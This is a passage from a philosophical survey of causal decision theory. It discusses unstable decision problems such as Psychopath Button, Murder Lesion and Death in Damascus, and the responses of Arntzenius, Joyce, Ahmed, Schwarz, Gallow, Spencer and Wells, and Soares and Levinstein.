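Arntzenius, by contrast, holds that rational people do not make decisions that they can already tell they will regret. He names this maxim after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien." His example is Psycho Johnny, a version of Psychopath Button in which pushing is worth −100 if Johnny is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't. Johnny initially thinks it 1% likely that he is a psychopath, so pushing is worth 8.9. Deciding to push would raise that probability to 90%, and pushing would then be worth −89. If he decides not to push, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath and wishes he had decided to push.

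To avoid this regret, Arntzenius proposes *deliberational decision theory*, which requires a rational agent to end deliberation in equilibrium. For Johnny this means thinking it 1/11 likely that he is a psychopath and 10/99 likely that he will push. (Arntzenius gives slightly lower figures, at which pushing is still worth 1.) Arntzenius calls this a *mixed decision*, by which he means ending deliberation with certain probabilities for one's acts. It doesn't involve a chance device, since people rarely have one available and having one would change the options. Arntzenius's theory therefore evaluates those probabilities instead of the acts themselves, which he admits is odd.

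Joyce shares much of this picture, including the role of equilibrium, but Arntzenius thinks unstable cases show CDT to be unsatisfactory, while Joyce thinks CDT handles them correctly by permitting any of the acts. Arntzenius presents the equilibrium requirement as an amendment to CDT, but Joyce thinks it follows from Full Information and so is already part of CDT. They also disagree about regret. Joyce thinks it matters only through its effect on expected utility, and if avoiding regret ever conflicts with maximizing expected utility, the agent should maximize. Armendt agrees with Joyce on this last point, because the agent would foresee regretting any pure act in these problems.

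Arntzenius's proposal may not even eliminate regret. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that it relies on a mistake about the value of mixed decisions. He illustrates the mistake with two pets, Tom and Tim, who are brothers and are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But if you have to bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose, because they are the same species.

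Plommer thinks that a mixed decision in Psychopath Button has the same flaw. In his version, Paul is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he pushes and 5% likely if he doesn't, with the same payoffs as Johnny. Paul is at equilibrium when he is 1/22 likely to push. Pushing and not pushing are then each worth 0, and Arntzenius's approach treats the mixed decision as worth 0 too. But if Paul does end up pushing, he is probably a psychopath, so the mixed decision is really worth

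1/22 × (0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10) ≈ −4.3

Once he has made it, he would rather have settled on either pure act.

The result holds for any two acts A and B in an unstable problem, as long as each act remains equally strong evidence about the state when it results from a mixed decision. U(A | B) is the value of A on the assumption that the agent ends up doing B. If she mixes the acts with probabilities p and 1 − p, the mixture is worth p · U(A | A) + (1 − p) · U(B | B), while simply doing A is worth p · U(A | A) + (1 − p) · U(A | B). Because the problem is unstable, U(A | B) is greater than U(B | B), so A is better than the mixture. The same argument shows that B is better than the mixture too. No option, pure or mixed, is ratifiable, and Plommer concludes that rationality can't require ratifiability, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible.

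This helps Joyce, because he permits the agent to shoot or refrain whether or not she has a ratifiable alternative. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's account for pure acts but thinks he is wrong to permit every mixed act. Whether Joyce is wrong depends on how the agent mixes the acts. A man facing Death gains nothing by tossing a coin if Death can foresee which city he will be in. In Murder Lesion, however, a physical coin could determine whether the agent shoots, with no influence from the lesion. Tossing it would then be worth 0, as Joyce says. Plommer replies that such a coin conflicts with the stipulation that the agent's acts are evidence about her condition. But that stipulation might cover only acts that people choose directly, not those they leave to a coin.

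Plommer also asks how anyone could carry out an unratifiable choice. If Paul sees his hand moving toward the button, he becomes more confident that he will push, and not pushing looks better again. Joyce's answer depends on the idea of picking, which also faces objections.

### Near-perfect correlation

The permission to shoot is hardest to accept when shooting is almost conclusive evidence of the lesion. Joyce imagines an equilibrium in which people with the lesion are 99.9% likely to shoot and people without it only 0.1% likely. He says that an agent who decides to shoot will then be more than 99.9% confident that she has the lesion. The correct figure is about 99.7%, because only a quarter of the probability is on the lesion to begin with:

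0.25 × 0.999 / (0.25 × 0.999 + 0.75 × 0.001) ≈ 0.997

Given that she shoots, the expected value of shooting is about −29.9. Joyce also considers a correlation so strong that a shooter has less than one chance in a billion of killing Alfred. He says that shooting never becomes utterly foolish, however strong the correlation. Shooters almost always miss, but people who refrain almost always pass up "a golden opportunity to kill Alfred". At equilibrium, the risk of shooting still exactly offsets the opportunity lost by refraining.

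Joyce suspects that people resist this because they find it hard to imagine a free choice that the lesion predicts so well. If the lesion settles what the agent does, she has no decision to make, so we can only predict her behavior, not advise her. If she does regard herself as free, so that preferring an act makes her more confident that she will do it, she will deliberate until she is indifferent between the acts. He concludes that the case is not a counterexample to CDT on either view.

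A causal decision theorist can't rely much on the suggestion that the agent has no decision to make. Newcomb's problem also involves a very reliable prediction, and CDT recommends taking both boxes on the assumption that the agent still has a choice. Someone who grants that the agent is free in Newcomb's problem needs a reason to deny it in Murder Lesion. The reply therefore depends mainly on the claim that a free agent should be indifferent.

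The poor results of shooters don't refute that claim on their own. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem also tend to end up with less, and Arntzenius gives an example in which people who follow EDT do worse. In it, Mary is 90% confident that the Yankees will win each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. The Red Sox bet pays more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose, so if she follows EDT, she always bets on the Red Sox. She then loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal decision theorist who bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents.

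Shooters in Murder Lesion lack an excuse available to people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty can say that she would have done even worse by taking it alone, but about 99.7% of shooters would have done better by refraining. Joyce can answer that more than 99.9% of those who refrain would have done better by shooting, so almost everyone chooses the worse of her two options. But a shooter who misses loses 30, while someone who refrains when she would have hit forgoes only 10. Joyce's balance accounts for this by giving the smaller loss a probability of 75% and the larger one 25%, based on the agent's beliefs before she decides. His reply therefore shows that CDT permits shooting but doesn't require it, however strong the correlation. It offers no new reason to prefer the 25% figure to someone who thinks that a 99.7% chance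 of missing should count against shooting.

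## Objections from added options: a second button, a coin and an envelope

Egan's examples give the agent a choice between two acts. Later critics added options, and some of the new cases are harder for Joyce than the originals.

### Ahmed's second button

Arif Ahmed defends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) he argues that Egan's cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem already does. In *Push the Button*, he adds that if the intuition against pressing is right, preferences in another case must violate transitivity, which he finds untenable. This is awkward for Joyce because it implies that a causal decision theorist should prefer pressing, not end up indifferent.

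Ahmed develops the argument in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, and Schwarz restates it with numbers in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. Button A is the one in Psychopath Button. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is not a sign of being a psychopath.

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
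| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Paul can only press B or do nothing, and thinks there is a 5% chance he is a psychopath. Pressing B is worth 4, so he should press it. Now suppose he has to press either A or B. A is better by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath, so CDT recommends A. Ahmed concludes that if A is better than B and B is better than doing nothing, A must be better than doing nothing.

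Schwarz replies that pressing A has a different value in each choice. When Paul has to press one of the buttons, he expects to press A, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath. He then expects −90 from A, which is still better than the −91 he expects from B. When he can press A or do nothing, he reaches equilibrium with a 10% inclination to press and a 90% inclination to refrain. Schwarz treats each act as a perfect sign of Paul's condition, so Paul thinks it 10% likely that he is a psychopath, and pressing A is worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0.

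Ahmed's argument would work if Paul's beliefs stayed the same throughout, but they change with his options. While he is 5% confident that he is a psychopath, A is worth 5, B is worth 4 and doing nothing is worth 0. Paul's options affect what he expects to do, which is evidence about whether he is a psychopath. His preferences are transitive at any one time, but they change from one choice to another because his beliefs change.

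This reply creates a problem when all three options are available. Schwarz says Paul should then again be 10% inclined to press A and 90% inclined to do nothing, which makes B worth −1. So B is better than doing nothing when those are the only options, but worse when A is also available. EDT avoids this reversal because the value it gives an act doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to do it. A causal decision theorist has to accept the reversal, but she can explain it by pointing out that Paul's inclination to press A is evidence that pressing B would kill him.

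Schwarz also finds the forced choice between A and B odd. Both buttons kill the psychopaths, so it is hard to see why only A would be a sign of psychopathy. He thinks the story makes sense only if psychopaths tend to follow CDT.

Ahmed also has a worry about agency, which is how Paul can be 90% confident that he will refrain if he is indifferent between pressing and refraining. Schwarz compares Paul to Buridan's ass, the proverbial donkey between two equally good stacks of hay. Someone in its position could resolve to take one stack and be confident of taking it while remaining indifferent. The comparison is imperfect because resolving to press A makes refraining look better, whereas choosing one stack doesn't make the other look better. Schwarz's other suggestion, which fits the case more closely, is that perhaps Paul's reasons control only how inclined he is toward each act, and some process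 below the level of reasons determines which one he performs.

### Picking, and paying for a coin

Joyce names this kind of process in "Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems", his chapter in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Ahmed (2018). In *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, a review of that book, Spencer says Joyce's chapter defends the claims that rationality requires an agent to reach a certain psychological equilibrium and that CDT never gives bad advice to an agent who has reached it. But the agent still has to act after reaching equilibrium.

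Joyce answers that she *picks*. To pick, he explains in a passage quoted in Gallow's review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, is to select among equally good acts without responding to differences in utility, which is "inherently arational". He gives the same answer to Plommer's question about how Paul could go through with pressing. Paul may well notice that refraining now looks better, but his deliberation is over and his pick is irrevocable, so he doesn't reconsider.

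Gallow tests this account with a version of a case by Ahmed. An evil genius makes you drink one of two vials. She has put poison in the one she predicted you would choose, and her predictions are right 60% of the time. For a trivial fee, you can toss a coin to choose the vial, and she can't predict how it will land. If she predicted that you would use the coin, she tossed a coin of her own to place the poison.

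Many people would pay, because choosing a vial yourself gives you a 40% chance of survival and the coin gives you 50%. But CDT never recommends paying. If q is your probability that the poison is on the left, your chance of surviving is 1 − q if you drink the left vial and q if you drink the right one. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. The coin gives you exactly 50% whatever q is, and you have to pay for it.

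Joyce suggests that people who want to pay are confusing this choice with another, in which you first decide whether to use the coin and, if you decline, pick a vial later. CDT does recommend paying in the two-stage version. There, your later pick is a future event that your present choice would bring about, not one of your current options, so CDT takes into account how such picks usually turn out. Declining the coin would cause you to make a pick with a 60% chance of killing you.

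Gallow, who describes himself as a "lapsed causal decision theorist", can't see why the two versions should differ. In both, your reasoning ends and an arational process takes over, with a 60% chance of leading you to the poison. Yet under CDT you should avoid a later pick but may pick now. Joyce can answer that in the one-stage version your options are the left vial, the right vial and the coin. Picking isn't a fourth option, so under CDT you don't compare it with the coin. This answer is consistent, but it relies on ignoring your knowledge that whichever vial you pick is more likely than not to be poisoned.

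Solomon offers a different defense, using a version in which Death waits in one of two cities. The chance that Death is in Aleppo is already either 1 or 0. If Death is there, tossing a coin instead of going to Aleppo raises your chance of survival by 0.5, and if not, it lowers it by 0.5. At equilibrium you think these cases equally likely, so Solomon finds it plausible that you should be indifferent between the two options. But someone who wants to pay for the coin toss will reply that the cases are no longer equally likely once you have picked Aleppo.

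How bad CDT's advice is depends on what Death can predict. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz distinguishes the coin from the *tie-break*, the process that determines what an undecided agent does. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the coin costs d.

| What Death can predict | Average for CDT | Average for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
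| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection assumes that Death can predict only the tie-break. Being undecided is then worse than any of the options, as in Death in Damascus without a coin, so Schwarz denies that CDT recommends it. But the agent can't settle on the coin either, because if she is confident that she will toss it, going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival for free. She therefore has no equilibrium.

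Schwarz considers saying that decision theory is silent here, or adding a rule for ranking states that aren't equilibria. By his measure, deciding to toss the coin is the best of these states, so CDT with the extra rule would agree with the intuition. Joyce doesn't need the rule if he can leave the value of being undecided out of the calculation. His account of picking is meant to justify leaving it out, but Gallow questions that part of his view.

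Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use Ahmed's case to argue for *functional decision theory*. In their version Death is a perfect predictor, survival is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. Under CDT, at least one of the two cities is always worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth $499. They conclude that CDT ignores a way in which Death's location depends on the agent's choice. In their theory, an agent treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks what would happen if that procedure had a different output. An accurate prediction would then have been different too, so she buys the coin.

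They concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, and that their own theory is incomplete because it still needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and of when two procedures count as similar. Their theory also sometimes conflicts with intuition. They criticize causal decision theorists for sometimes shooting in Murder Lesion, but their own theory recommends shooting on the one reading of the case that they work out in detail. On that reading, the lesion affects what people do only by bypassing their reasoning, so an agent whose reasoning controls her choice can ignore the correlation. Shooting is then worth 2 to her, as in CDT's first calculation.

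### The Frustrater

The coin isn't a safe option, since half the people who use it die. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, describes a case with a safe option. The agent may take either an envelope or one of two boxes, A and B. The envelope holds $40, and the boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, puts all $100 in B if she predicted that the agent would take A, and all of it in A if she predicted B. If she predicted the envelope, she puts $50 in each box.

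Spencer and Wells think the agent is rationally required to take the envelope, but CDT never permits it. Whatever she believes, her expected values for the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, which is more than the envelope is worth. As she deliberates, leaning more toward A makes B look better, and vice versa. If she leans more toward the envelope, she expects to find $50 in each box, so both look better than the envelope. Her probability of taking the envelope therefore falls to zero, and she ends up picking a box that is probably empty.

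People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can blame their poor results on an opaque box that was already empty, but people who take a box in the Frustrater can't, because everyone's boxes hold $100 in total. Joyce can still say that taking the envelope is also a mistake, since someone who takes it can be nearly certain that either box would have given her $10 more. But that loss is small compared with the $40 that someone gives up by taking an empty box.

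Spencer and Wells use another case to reject a principle that most causal decision theorists rely on. The agent presses a white or a black button with either hand. One button pays $100 and the other nothing, and using the right hand adds $5. The predictor puts the $100 behind the button she expects the agent not to press. She is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% about left-handed ones, so right-handers average $15 and left-handers $50. Spencer and Wells point out that luck can't explain the difference, since everyone chooses in a room that holds exactly $105. They conclude that the agent should use her left hand, even though pressing the same button with her right hand would certainly have earned her $5 more.

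Spencer and Wells still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They think an agent must maximize causal expected utility only when it can guide her, and this requires that she can know both what she will choose and that it is the best choice. She can know this in Newcomb's problem but not in the Frustrater. Joyce could accept that nothing guides the final pick, since he calls picking arational, but he would deny that this makes it rational to take an envelope worth less than one of the boxes.

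Solomon thinks risk aversion explains the appeal of the envelope, as it might explain the reaction to Psychopath Button. Suppose that a cautious agent again squares her chances of doing better, and that she thinks it 50% likely that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25% likely that she predicted each box. Each box is then worth

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

so the envelope is better. If the Frustrater is 90% reliable, the agent reaches equilibrium about 85% likely to take the envelope and 7% likely to take each box. Causal decision theorists can then either accept this kind of risk aversion and permit the envelope, or call it irrational and dismiss the intuition.

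Neither response gives Spencer and Wells all they want. Even a cautious agent prefers a box if she is sure enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope, so the envelope is at most permissible. Solomon replies that only the probabilities conditional on each act could make it compulsory, and causal decision theorists already reject using those. The coin case also suggests that risk aversion isn't the whole explanation, because many people want to pay for the coin even though, as Solomon acknowledges, risk aversion gives them no reason to. They may be reacting to their own choice being a bad sign, which is also a feature of the Frustrater case.

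Solomon also considers a sequel by Spencer in which the agent first chooses between a room where she gets $35 and a room where she faces the Frustrater. A risk-neutral causal decision theorist takes the $35, because she expects that in the Frustrater's room she would take a box and probably get nothing. Spencer finds this irrational, since she could enter that room and take the envelope with $40. Solomon answers that a risk-averse agent would expect to take the envelope, and so would enter. But at the equilibrium just described, she has about a 13% chance of ending up with nothing. If she squares her chances here as well, entering is worth only about $30, and she should still take the $35. Solomon's answer works only if the agent is more certain of taking the envelope than she is at that equilibrium.

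### The price of stable advice

These cases might suggest replacing CDT with a theory whose advice doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives an example that makes this attractive. Door P pays $100, door X costs $100, and door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would choose X, and nothing otherwise. An agent who is almost certain she will choose X should choose Q, according to CDT applied to her current beliefs. This is bad advice, because anyone who follows it gets nothing. Joyce's agent instead keeps deliberating. As she becomes less inclined to choose X, she comes to expect Q to be empty and ends up choosing P.

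Gallow calls a theory *stable* if it ranks acts using only their value in each state and the probability of each state given each act. EDT is stable, for example. Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies the *Sure Thing Principle*. This principle applies when an agent's choice has no effect on whether some event occurs, and two acts are equally rational if the event doesn't occur. It requires her to rank the acts as she would if the event did occur.

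Death in Damascus illustrates the proof. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Death ignores his appointment book and waits in Damascus. Otherwise he follows the book, which is never wrong. Aleppo is better if he ignores the book, and the two cities are equally good if he follows it, since the problem is then symmetrical. By the Sure Thing Principle, Aleppo is better overall.

| | Given that the man goes to Aleppo | Given that he stays in Damascus |
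|---|---|---|
| Chance that Aleppo would save him | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that Damascus would save him | 0.9 | 0 |

Gallow assumes that a risk-neutral agent treats an expected amount like a certain one, so a stable theory has to rank the cities using only these four numbers. The Sure Thing Principle also implies that adding the same amount to both numbers in a column, or multiplying both by the same positive number, can't affect the ranking. Subtracting 0.1 from each number in the first column and dividing the results by 0.8 gives 0 and 1, which turns the table into the one from the original Death in Damascus. The cities should therefore tie, which contradicts the earlier result. The proof also assumes that an act is irrational if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative.

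Joyce's theory isn't stable in Gallow's sense, because its advice can depend on where deliberation starts, but Gallow notes that it violates the Sure Thing Principle too. In the example, the man reaches equilibrium when he is about 56% likely to go to Aleppo. Each city then gives him a 50% chance of survival, so Joyce's theory permits both, while the principle permits only Aleppo.

The violation has the same source as the reversal in Ahmed's second-button case. For any fixed set of beliefs, causal expected utility satisfies the Sure Thing Principle. Joyce's theory violates it because the man would have different beliefs about his choice if he knew that Death was following the book. Armendt's version of CDT, which evaluates acts by the agent's beliefs at each moment, satisfies the principle, but it also recommends door Q to someone who is almost certain she will choose X.
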